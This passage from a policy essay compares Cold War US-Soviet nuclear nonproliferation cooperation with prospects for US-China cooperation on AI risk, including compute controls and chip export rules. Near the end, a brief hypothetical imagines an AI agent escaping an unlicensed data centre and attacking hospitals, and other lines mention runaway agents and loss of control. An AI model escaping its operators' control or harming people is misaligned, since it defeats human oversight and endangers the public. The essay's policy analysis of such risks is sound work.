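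American officials did not think the promises were enough. On the same day, the State Department's *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977) warned Carter that South Africa could still prepare a test at very short notice. Joining the NPT would not have opened the Kalahari site to inspectors, because South Africa had declared no nuclear material there. Safeguards would also normally take 18 months to begin, long enough to stockpile highly enriched uranium. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, nevertheless rejected a demand to dismantle the site as "too much to ask". According to Pierce's *Turns Out We Came Closer Than We Knew* (2023), Carter mainly wanted to prevent a test and was willing to let the South Africans "save face". He also needed their help in ending white minority rule in neighbouring Rhodesia.

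Seven months later Moscow warned that South Africa was building a second test site and a reactor to make plutonium. The Americans replied that they had no information about either and asked for more evidence. The United States offered South Africa continued nuclear cooperation if it accepted inspections, while Moscow wanted the Americans to apply more pressure and use the UN Security Council. The State Department's *Non-Paper to Dobrynin on South African Nuclear Test Site* contains both sides' messages.

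In its reply, the United States also said that nothing suggested South Africa was breaking its promises. American analysts had been less reassuring in August, when they told the White House that they expected South Africa to continue its weapons programme and eventually test a bomb, as Brzezinski (1977) reported in *Information Items*.

The analysts were right about the programme. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s and was working on a seventh when it stopped, according to Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb*. Superpower pressure probably prevented a test in 1977, but it did not stop South Africa from building the bomb. South Africa never acknowledged a later test. Moscow also gave up almost nothing by applying pressure, because it already opposed South Africa's anti-communist government. Any losses from punishing South Africa would have fallen on Washington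 and its allies.

### Pressure on friends, and regular talks

Each superpower pressured governments that depended on it. In the mid-1970s the United States made South Korea cancel its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium, and it twice forced Taiwan to stop suspicious nuclear work. The Soviet Union generally required its Eastern European allies to return used reactor fuel, which contains plutonium. It also insisted that Libya join the NPT before receiving a research reactor, and it persuaded North Korea to join in 1985, though North Korea later built a bomb.

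From late 1982, American and Soviet officials met about twice a year to discuss proliferation. They compared concerns about particular countries and prepared for IAEA meetings and conferences on the NPT. These talks continued after the Soviet Union walked out of missile negotiations with the United States in November 1983, during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War. Meetings among specialists were easier to keep going than arms negotiations because neither side had to give up weapons and both had a long-standing interest in the treaty.

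### Israel, India and Pakistan

The superpowers did much less when enforcement would have meant losing a valuable partner. Israel had probably built its first nuclear weapons by the late 1960s. The United States sold it advanced F-4 fighter jets in 1968 without requiring it to sign the NPT. Kissinger later tolerated Israel's programme, but tried much harder to stop Pakistan's in 1975–76.

Neither superpower was willing to push India towards the other over its 1974 nuclear test. The Soviet Union, which had a friendship treaty with India, did not condemn the test and later sold India heavy water under safeguards. The United States also reacted mildly, although the test led it to organise the countries that supplied nuclear technology.

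Pakistan benefited from the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 because the United States needed a base from which to arm Afghan fighters. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Hal Brands quotes him in Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, in which historians and political scientists review research on proliferation.

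The scholars Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller are less critical. They find that even after Washington had failed to stop the Israeli, South African and Pakistani programmes, it kept pressing the three states to conceal their weapons and not to test them. This was a real limit, and Pakistan did not test until 1998. But Macdonald suspects that the United States would have gone further if these states had mattered less to its strategy.

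### Why did they cooperate?

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman give the two superpowers a larger role than other explanations do. They argue that each superpower learned from France and China that allies with nuclear weapons become harder to control. Each then had a reason to stop its other allies from getting them. But if only one did so, it would bear the burden while its rival remained free to arm its own allies. The two therefore worked together to share the burden and avoid being exploited.

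The United States and the Soviet Union could not have coerced every country. Coe and Vaynman think the arrangement worked because most countries preferred a world with few nuclear states and complied voluntarily, so the superpowers had only a few to punish. They support this with a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the treaty system greatly reduced proliferation.

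Gavin (2015) argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* that stopping nuclear proliferation was a long-standing American aim in its own right, alongside containing the Soviet Union and promoting liberal capitalism. The United States used treaties, threats and promises of protection to try to keep both allies and enemies from getting nuclear weapons. On this view, cooperation with the Soviet Union was one of several useful methods.

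In his review in the Maddux and Macdonald collection, the historian Leopoldo Nuti thinks both theories neglect the wider Cold War. He argues that once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, Washington had to avoid war and could no longer risk sharing control of nuclear weapons with its allies. He also thinks Moscow cared much more about West Germany than about China.

Nuti's account fits the NPT negotiations best. Moscow refused to help against China but pressed for years to keep West Germany away from nuclear weapons, and the negotiations moved forward when Washington gave up its plan for a NATO nuclear fleet. If China's disobedience had been the main reason for Soviet cooperation, Khrushchev should have shown more interest in cooperating in 1963, when the Soviet quarrel with China was already bitter. Coe and Vaynman could reply that by then it was too late to stop China easily.

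Their theory works better for the period after 1968. It comes close to predicting Kissinger's insistence on sharing responsibility with other suppliers, the pressure each superpower put on its own allies, and the long series of bilateral talks. It explains less about France, which was not a superpower but could still block stricter rules. Gavin can explain why Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan regardless of what Moscow did. His claim that the American aim was constant fits less well with Kissinger's early indifference to the NPT or with the treatment of Israel and Pakistan.

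Other scholars focus more on the countries that had to give up the bomb. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* treats proliferation as many local prisoner's dilemmas between neighbouring rivals. The superpowers can bring such states into the treaty with a mix of threats and bribes. A promise that a neighbour will not get the bomb may then persuade a government as effectively as a threat against it.

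Many smaller states had their own reasons to want a treaty. Ireland began campaigning for one at the United Nations in 1958, a decade before the superpowers finished it. Sweden had the industry to build a bomb and did serious research on one, but gave up in the 1960s because of the cost, opposition at home and doubts that a small arsenal would make it safer. More than 30 states have explored nuclear weapons, and nine have them today. Superpower pressure explains some of that difference, but the superpowers would have had a much harder time if most governments had wanted the bomb as badly as Pakistan did.

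## Does that experience carry over to AI and to the United States and China?

Supporters of joint management treat the Cold War as proof that enemies can contain a shared danger. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues that rival powers have already done this with nuclear and cyber threats. The argument depends on AI spreading enough like nuclear technology for similar methods to work, and on Washington and Beijing being able to cooperate as Washington and Moscow did. So far, the United States and China have a mixed record of cooperation on terrorism, North Korea, hacking, drugs and disease.

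*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It concludes that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. The table compares AI with the nuclear case on eight conditions that helped or hindered nuclear nonproliferation.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons, 1960s and 1970s | AI, late 2026 | Damage to the analogy |
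|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium for every bomb | Thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it | Moderate |
| Suppliers | Seven countries in 1975, including the Soviet Union | A few companies, mostly in the United States and friendly economies | Serious |
| Ownership | Governments owned the weapons and controlled most of the industry | Private companies lead | Small |
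| Ease of copying | Each bomb needed new material | Anyone with the file has the whole model | Serious |
| Civilian value | Electricity and medicine, fairly easy to tell from weapons work | One model can serve a scientist and an attacker | Serious for broad limits, small for narrow ones |
| Visibility to inspectors | Large plants and radioactive material | Large data centres, but also software and small clusters of chips | Moderate |
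| Race between the leaders | Continuing, though each could already devastate the other | Continuing, and nobody knows what a lead is worth | Serious for limits on each other, small for limits on terrorists |
| Feared third party | Mostly states | Small groups as well as states | Serious |

### Which differences matter most?

Of the differences between AI and nuclear technology, private ownership weakens the comparison least. *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) lists it among five reasons why AI is harder to manage than nuclear arms. Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, notes that talks must now involve many competing companies. But private firms also built reactors for export in the 1970s, and their governments licensed the sales. Governments also have few AI companies to supervise. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI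 computing power at the end of 2025, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Washington has already shown that one order can take a model off the market, and Beijing has even more power over its companies.

AI's civilian value is a bigger problem. Sullivan points out that the line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly clear, and that the IAEA has long experience policing it. A country could join the NPT and still have reactors. A government that gave up the best AI models would lose a tool useful across most of its economy, so few would agree to broad limits. Under the proposed ban on releasing models with expert virology skills, governments would give up far less.

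AI models are easier to copy than nuclear weapons, and this weakens the analogy more than any other difference. A. Q. Khan left the Netherlands in 1975 with stolen designs for enrichment machines, but Pakistan still needed most of a decade to produce material for a bomb, which gave governments time to notice and respond. Someone who steals a finished AI model can use it the same day. Hatz cites work on computing power by Sastry and colleagues, who compare chips with uranium but acknowledge that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

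How well the analogy holds also depends on who the third party is. Under the NPT, governments made promises that most of them were willing to keep, but a terrorist group will not sign a treaty. Zheng, in the Brookings collection, argues that the nuclear system still held terrorists back indirectly by making states guard dangerous material and control their own companies. A similar system for AI could make states guard the weights of closed models, but it could do nothing about models that developers had already published. Loss of control fits the analogy worst, since the danger would come from one of the two leading countries' own systems.

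The race between the United States and China is less of an obstacle to cooperation than it seems. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles for two decades after they signed the NPT. They could cooperate because keeping the bomb from West Germany or South Korea did not decide which superpower was ahead. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, argue that the treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. This is a strong reason to doubt that the United States and China will agree to limit their own AI development, but a weak reason to doubt that they can cooperate to keep pathogen designs from terrorists.

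Supporters of the analogy most often overlook a difference in supply. The Soviet Union was itself a nuclear supplier and met with the others in London in 1975, but China depends heavily on foreign chip technology. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the American chip controls of October 2022 as the start of a de facto nonproliferation regime. But those controls are meant to keep technology from China, so they are more like CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western countries kept technology from the Soviet bloc, than the suppliers' group that Moscow joined.

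A plan that made the controls permanent would probably fail as the Baruch Plan did. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union rejected that plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. To avoid this, the *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposal would let any country buy large numbers of advanced chips once it has accepted and complied with safety and security rules. The offer would be valuable to China only if the United States were willing to sell it the chips.

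### Can chips do the job of uranium?

The best case for a nuclear-style system is that few places can make advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds similarities between chips and nuclear material: both require large investments, officials can count them, and both pass through a concentrated supply chain. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, using equipment and memory from a handful of suppliers. New factories take so long to develop that this concentration should last for some years.

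The United States and China also have most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so the two governments have authority over roughly four-fifths of it. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train. No terrorist group could assemble that many in secret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore proposes a treaty under which a council led by the two countries would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

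Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to keep the option of such a ban, but he also makes many of the arguments against relying on chips. A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Developers also keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. The amount needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, depending on the estimate.

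The effect builds up quickly. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. If the requirement fell threefold a year, training an equally capable model would take about 1,200 chips after four years. If it fell sixtyfold a year, fewer than 30 chips would be enough after two years. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight limits on computing power would slow this kind of progress dramatically.

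Smugglers already get chips past the choke point. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips to China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Smuggling on that scale probably requires companies, warehouses and data centres, so it is better evidence of what a large state can obtain than of what a terrorist can.

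*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the best answer to the argument from falling costs. The advances that lower costs also make large training runs more productive, so whoever has the most chips stays ahead. Those leaders can use their better models to build defences against older ones, so an agreement need only govern the most advanced models at any time. This is persuasive for hacking, where a stronger model can find and repair flaws before a weaker one exploits them, but much less so for biological weapons. A model that can help someone make a dangerous virus remains just as useful to the attacker when a better model exists elsewhere, and a vaccine takes months to make and distribute even if AI designs it in a day.

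A chip regime could therefore delay the training of dangerous models but could not recall one after its release, so it would provide a smaller benefit than uranium controls did. The regime would also have to start early, whereas the nuclear suppliers organised only after India's nuclear test.

### Terrorism and North Korea

American and Chinese officials have worked together on several common threats since 2001. Chan, in the Brookings collection, says they cooperated on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs, though only "to a limited degree".

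After the attacks of 11 September 2001, China voted for the American-backed counterterrorism resolutions in the UN Security Council. It let the FBI open an office in Beijing in 2002. In 2003 it joined an American programme that checks shipping containers for weapons before they leave foreign ports, and American customs officers later worked in Shanghai and Shenzhen. The United States in turn put the East Turkestan Islamic Movement on a terrorism list in 2002.

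The practical work on ports held up better than the political understanding. Washington refused to send Uighur prisoners from Guantánamo Bay back to China and resettled them in other countries. After China began mass detentions in Xinjiang in 2017, American officials increasingly saw its counterterrorism policy as repression. Cooperation shrank because the two governments no longer agreed on who the terrorists were, though neither formally ended it.

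North Korea is a closer parallel to the nuclear history. In August 2003 China brought North Korea together with the United States, South Korea, Japan and Russia in the Six-Party Talks. In September 2005 North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and return to the NPT. It soon boycotted the talks over American action against a Macau bank that held its money, and in October 2006 it tested a bomb. China then voted for UN sanctions. Under another deal in 2007, North Korea shut down its plutonium reactor in return for fuel oil, and in 2008 it blew up the reactor's cooling tower. But the negotiators failed to agree on how to verify its nuclear activities. In April 2009, after the Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, North Korea quit the talks.

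Washington and Beijing kept cooperating for a while without the talks, agreeing on increasingly severe UN sanctions up to 2017. But in May 2022 China and Russia vetoed an American proposal for more. China did not want North Korea to have nuclear weapons, but it feared a collapse on its border more. Other interests had also outweighed preventing proliferation during the Cold War, in the cases of Israel and Pakistan.

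### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

In September 2015 President Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. The agreement did not cover spying on each other's governments. They also set up regular talks on cybercrime and a hotline. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking the year before, and the Obama administration was preparing sanctions in the weeks before the agreement.

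The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen by about 90% in two years, but most of the decline came before the agreement. FireEye also cited Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and the American charges and threats as factors. The remaining hackers may have become harder to detect, which would make the fall look larger than it was.

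By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month, U.S. prosecutors charged two men with working with China's Ministry of State Security to hack companies. Neither government had withdrawn from the agreement, but by then they were in a trade war. Washington had already imposed tariffs, partly because of technology theft, so the threat of penalties no longer gave Beijing much reason to comply.

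The cyber agreement that GCSP cites as a precedent probably reduced commercial hacking, but only for a time, and outsiders could at least look for violations. A promise about what a model will refuse would in one way be easier to check, because anyone with access can test the model, whereas the victim of a careful hack may never notice it.

### Fentanyl

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that kills tens of thousands of Americans a year. In December 2018 Xi promised Trump that China would control all its variants as a class, and China did so in May 2019. Direct shipments from China to the United States fell sharply, but traffickers in Mexico began making the drug themselves from precursor chemicals, many of which they bought from China. Traffickers got around the controls even though China kept its promise, much as an attacker refused by one AI model can turn to another.

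China suspended the cooperation in August 2022 and resumed it when Xi met Biden in November 2023. That month the United States removed a Chinese police forensic institute from its trade blacklist, as China had long demanded.

Trump imposed a fentanyl-related tariff on Chinese goods in 2025 and reduced it after the Busan meeting. That November, China began requiring permits to export 13 chemicals to the United States, Mexico and Canada. It added three in May 2026 and two in September, for a total of 18, according to Associated Press' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The first two steps followed meetings between Trump and Xi, and China announced the latest just before another.

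The US Supreme Court struck down the tariff in February 2026, but China still added chemicals in May and September. Its cooperation did not depend only on that penalty, although Beijing also wanted to preserve the wider trade truce. After American officials passed on information about two suspects in May, Chinese police arrested 21 people in August, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). Xinhua, a state agency, had reason to present the case favorably because it wrote the story two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. It also reports that the two countries' exchange on drug intelligence, set up in 2002, held its 11th meeting in February. The exchange has met less than once every two years, but it has outlasted four presidents.

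### From SARS to COVID-19

In late 2002 a new disease, SARS, appeared in southern China, and officials concealed its extent for months. The embarrassment this caused helped produce one of the most useful partnerships between the two countries. In 2005 their health ministries set up a joint programme on emerging infections, and American specialists worked with China's disease control centre. When a new bird flu, H7N9, began infecting people in 2013, Chinese scientists quickly published its genetic sequence and shared virus samples. American and Chinese teams also worked alongside each other against Ebola in West Africa.

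The partnership had weakened well before COVID-19. In 2018 the New York Times reported that China had withheld newer H7N9 samples for more than a year. Reuters later found that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had cut its staff in China from about 47 to about 14 since January 2017, and that an American who trained Chinese epidemiologists had left in 2019 without a replacement. Neither government suffered an immediate loss from these decisions, because there was no epidemic at the time.

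In January 2020 China did not accept the United States' offer to send a team of American experts. By the summer the two governments were accusing each other of causing or spreading COVID-19, and Trump had announced that the United States would leave the World Health Organization. SARS had instead led the two countries to prepare together, but it had killed nobody in the United States, so American politicians had much less reason to look for someone to blame.

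### When talks stop over something else

Linkage, the practice of making talks on one subject depend on a dispute about another, can halt even useful cooperation. On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled three sets of military talks. It also suspended work on five subjects unrelated to Taiwan: drugs, transnational crime, legal assistance, illegal migrants and climate change. The climate talks restarted after about three months, but those on drugs and between the armed forces took more than a year to resume.

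One of the cancelled meetings was the regular session under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), in which officers discuss how to avoid accidents at sea and in the air. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends the same format for talks on AI. Copying the MMCA would give officials a familiar structure, but MMCA talks have been suspended before.

China did the same thing on a smaller scale in July 2024, when it suspended talks on nuclear arms control and nonproliferation because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. Those talks had been held only once. This time the two sides kept other work going. Their officials met to discuss drugs two weeks later, and in November Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on human control over nuclear weapons. Sullivan writes that this one-sentence agreement took more than a year to negotiate, partly because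 Beijing is sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk and partly because Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere.

Washington also ties talks to other disputes. In February 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing because a Chinese surveillance balloon had flown over the United States. After the Americans shot it down, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI incident channel could fail in the same way, since a serious incident might well happen during a crisis or cause one. Unofficial talks are less exposed to such disputes. Tech Policy Press notes that expert dialogues on AI continued after the official ones stalled in 2024.

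The new AI talks have survived two quarrels so far. In July 2026 a dispute over Chinese models threatened to derail the meeting planned for September, according to Pakistan Today's *US-China AI dispute threatens safety dialogue* (2026), but the officials met anyway. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that China threatened on 17 November to retaliate against new American chip restrictions. Xi still met Trump two days later, and the two reached the understanding on military AI, according to Bessent in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A crisis over Taiwan would be a harder test, since both quarrels were about technology and the trade truce, due to expire in January, gave Beijing another reason to keep talking.

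### Where cooperation lasted

Cooperation held up best when officials had a specific job and the other side could see whether they had done it. For example, China can put a chemical on a control list and American officials can watch what happens to shipments, or customs officers can scan a container. North Korea's promise to give up its whole nuclear programme was far more ambitious, and the talks broke down over how to check it.

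Promises also lasted longer when there was a penalty for breaking them or a reward for keeping them. China stole fewer trade secrets while American sanctions seemed likely but avoidable, and it returned to the drug talks when Washington lifted a restriction on a Chinese police laboratory. Regular meetings between the two presidents also seem to have helped, because officials needed something to announce. Progress may slow once the meetings stop.

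Cooperation also depended on whether either government had a use for the third party. Neither gains much from a fentanyl dealer, but Beijing needed North Korea as a neighbour, and a government that employs hackers will protect some of them.

A government is most tempted to link cooperation to other disputes when the other side needs the cooperation more. American and Soviet officials kept discussing nonproliferation through the crisis of 1983 partly because neither side could have hurt the other much by staying away. China could put pressure on Washington by stopping the drug talks in 2022, since fentanyl was killing Americans and very few Chinese. AI talks will be harder to use as leverage if they deal with dangers that both governments fear about equally, such as a contagious pathogen. Warnings about runaway AI agents are easier to use that way. As long as most of the serious accidents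 come from American laboratories, Beijing has more to lose if the warnings stop, and Washington might be the one to stop them.

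## Do American chip export controls stand in the way?

American restrictions on selling AI chips to China are harder to keep out of AI talks than a dispute over Taiwan, because they concern the technology under discussion. Critics argue that the restrictions make Beijing unwilling to discuss common threats and will lead China to make its own chips, which would be harder for outsiders to monitor. Supporters answer that the restrictions give Washington something to trade and allow more time to make AI safer. More than one of these claims could be true.

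### From a broad ban to licensed sales

The controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. A year later it tightened the rules to stop China from buying or making advanced chips that BIS called "critical for military advantage". In December 2024 it also restricted the fast memory that AI chips need. The purpose had widened by then. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the December rules as aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI.

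Trump kept most of these restrictions. In early 2025 he also banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with them, but he later relented. On 8 December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. The next month BIS stopped presuming it would refuse such sales and began reviewing them case by case, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

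The licences cap shipments to China at half the number of chips sold to customers in the United States, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Eases Rules on Exports of Chips to China* (2026)). An independent American laboratory must also test the chips before export. At the same time, Trump imposed a 25% duty on imports of similar chips (Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026)). Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, so sending them through an American laboratory lets the government collect a share of the price through the duty.

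### The rule of November 2026

These controls applied to chips that companies bought, so a Chinese company could still rent computing power from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. On 16 November 2026, BIS moved to stop this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

| | When a supplier needs a licence | Main exemption |
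|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power | If it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide large amounts to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo | Systems used only to recommend products or content |
| Chips sent to certain countries | For any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Recipients with American headquarters or parent companies, if the supplier files reports |

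BIS sets the threshold for rented computing at 12 million units of "total processing performance", its measure of computing power. That equals about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, or about 750 of the older H100s. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 chips or more, so the rule also covers much smaller projects. A Chinese social media company could rent thousands of chips to recommend videos to its users, but would need a licensed supplier to train a chatbot on the same chips.

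Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Some may challenge the rule in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and that Congress has not passed a bill that would have given BIS clear authority over such services.

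China objected the next day. Its Commerce Ministry said the United States was interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and other countries, contrary to what the two presidents had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Neither ministry threatened the AI dialogue in the statements the newspaper quotes.

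### Have the controls poisoned the talks?

Chinese officials said at talks in Geneva in May 2024 that progress on AI safety depended on the United States unwinding its chip controls, according to former Biden administration officials cited in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). This is the American side's version, but it is consistent with Xi having repeatedly raised the controls in his meetings with Biden. The Geneva talks had no second round.

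By September 2026 Beijing no longer insisted on this. Greer said the controls were not part of the AI discussions in New York, yet China accepted both the dialogue and the incident channel. Its list of eight results from the Washington summit did not mention export controls. Two months later, Xi met Trump three days after BIS released its new rule. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI. The account didn't mention chips, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Bessent said afterwards that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips.

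Most of the controls were in force on both occasions, so they alone cannot explain why Beijing linked the subjects in 2024 and separated them in 2026. Kyle Chan thinks China has become more confident that it can make its own chips. The trade truce also gave Beijing more to lose. Xi may also see Trump as his best protection against further controls, as Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. She says Chinese officials attributed the new restrictions to divisions in the American government, which made a good relationship with the president more valuable.

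The rule's timing also had domestic explanations. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy for Biden, linked it to Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's resignation a few days earlier in a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy. A Chinese academic quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* blamed political pressure and rivalry between American departments. A government that believes such explanations has less reason to treat new controls as a deliberate attack on the talks. But Trump apparently saw some risk of offence. Asked on 16 November about divisions over how hard to press Beijing, he said it was unwise to "insult China just before you get there".

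Beijing has generally retaliated against chip controls by restricting mineral exports. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the day after the December 2024 rules. It suspended that ban during the trade truce, but the suspension was only days from expiring when Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in The Korea Times, expects China to answer new controls with limits on rare earths. Such limits can hurt American manufacturers quickly, whereas China would gain little by refusing to hear about a runaway American AI agent.

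### Did only thin cooperation survive?

A sceptic could reply that Beijing kept AI risk separate from the chip dispute only because little was at stake. The two governments have promised to talk and to warn each other, but neither has accepted limits on its laboratories. The controls may mostly hinder deeper cooperation, which nobody has tried yet.

A joint register of chips would require China to say how many it has and where they are. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers supplied about a third of them, so an honest declaration would give American prosecutors leads. The November rule extends the problem to rented chips. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent escapes from an unlicensed data centre in Malaysia and starts attacking hospitals. Chinese officials could not tell Washington where to find the computers without exposing the company and its supplier to penalties. They might delay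 the warning or leave out the location, which the people trying to stop the agent would need most.

The controls are only one reason cooperation is limited. Both governments put AI development first, and they would still have to agree on what counts as an incident even if Washington lifted every chip control. The controls seem to be a serious obstacle to inspections and registers, but a minor one to warnings and expert discussions. The two governments could reduce the damage to cooperation by promising not to use information from the incident channel to prosecute export violations, though American officials might be reluctant to overlook evidence of smuggling.

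### Do they give Washington something to trade?

The United States has bargained over export controls before. In the Busan deal of 2025, it suspended for a year a rule that extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, and China suspended new controls on rare earths. Beijing therefore values relief from at least some controls, and Washington will grant it if offered enough in return. So far Washington has eased controls in exchange for minerals and money rather than safety commitments.

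Beijing valued H200 chips less than American officials may have expected. In January 2026, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). By mid-July, Washington had licensed more buyers, but deliveries remained negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

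By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, a tenth of what their American licences allowed. Goel cites the Financial Times for these figures in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*, and adds that Nvidia had about 500,000 of the chips in stock, mainly for Chinese customers. Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, to protect Chinese chipmakers. It would therefore make few concessions in exchange for more H200s.

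Offering better chips might win more cooperation from China. Goel reports that most Chinese AI companies still rely on Nvidia to train their models, and that regulators let the H200s in so that the leading developers could keep up. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain banned. In The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28*, Greer called America's best chips "crown jewels" and said the negotiations did not cover them. Trump has suggested selling Blackwells to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

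Rented computing power may be more useful to offer. Beijing objected to losing it, and BIS has promised to consider licences case by case. The rule is also open to public comment until January, around when the trade truce expires. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury, which leads the AI talks, and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, so Bessent is better placed than most negotiators to offer changes to it. Doing so might be politically difficult for him, since he had publicly complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict Nvidia's sales.

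### Do they buy time for safety?

If Chinese laboratories are further behind, American ones can spend longer testing a model without losing their lead. Washington would also have more time to repair software before a Chinese model with weaker safeguards could find the flaws. Both benefits depend on the controls slowing China down and on Americans using the extra time for safety.

The controls have probably helped create a large gap in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022, and Huawei still produces only a small fraction of what Nvidia does. Without the controls, Chinese companies would surely have bought more American chips, though we cannot tell how many Beijing would have allowed in.

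The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about six months behind, and Kimi K3 almost matched the most advanced American models, according to Goel. Efficient engineering explains some of this, and distillation and chips that got past the controls may explain more. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, American prosecutors unsealed a smuggling case involving $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to the technology company Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, or less than 1% of Epoch AI's middle estimate of how many had been smuggled by the end of 2025. The Chinese total may also leave out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

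Washington has used little of this lead for safety. Critics of the proposed 90-day review of new models persuaded Trump to cut it to 30 days, although even 90 days would have taken at most about half of a six-month lead. Greer described the chip controls as the way the United States stays "ahead in the race", which is a reason to preserve the lead rather than use it for safety.

Supporters of the controls can reply that American companies would feel even less able to wait if China had caught up with them. That is plausible, though nobody can test it. But the controls may also make AI less safe, because a shortage of chips is one reason Chinese companies release their models openly.

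### Do they push China towards its own chips?

China is replacing foreign chips. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80% of the country's AI server market in 2026, and foreign suppliers' share to fall from 34% to 21% in a year, according to The Korea Times. But the controls have restricted that market, so a large share of it does not mean that China makes enough chips to match the United States. Huawei's low output suggests that China is still far from doing so.

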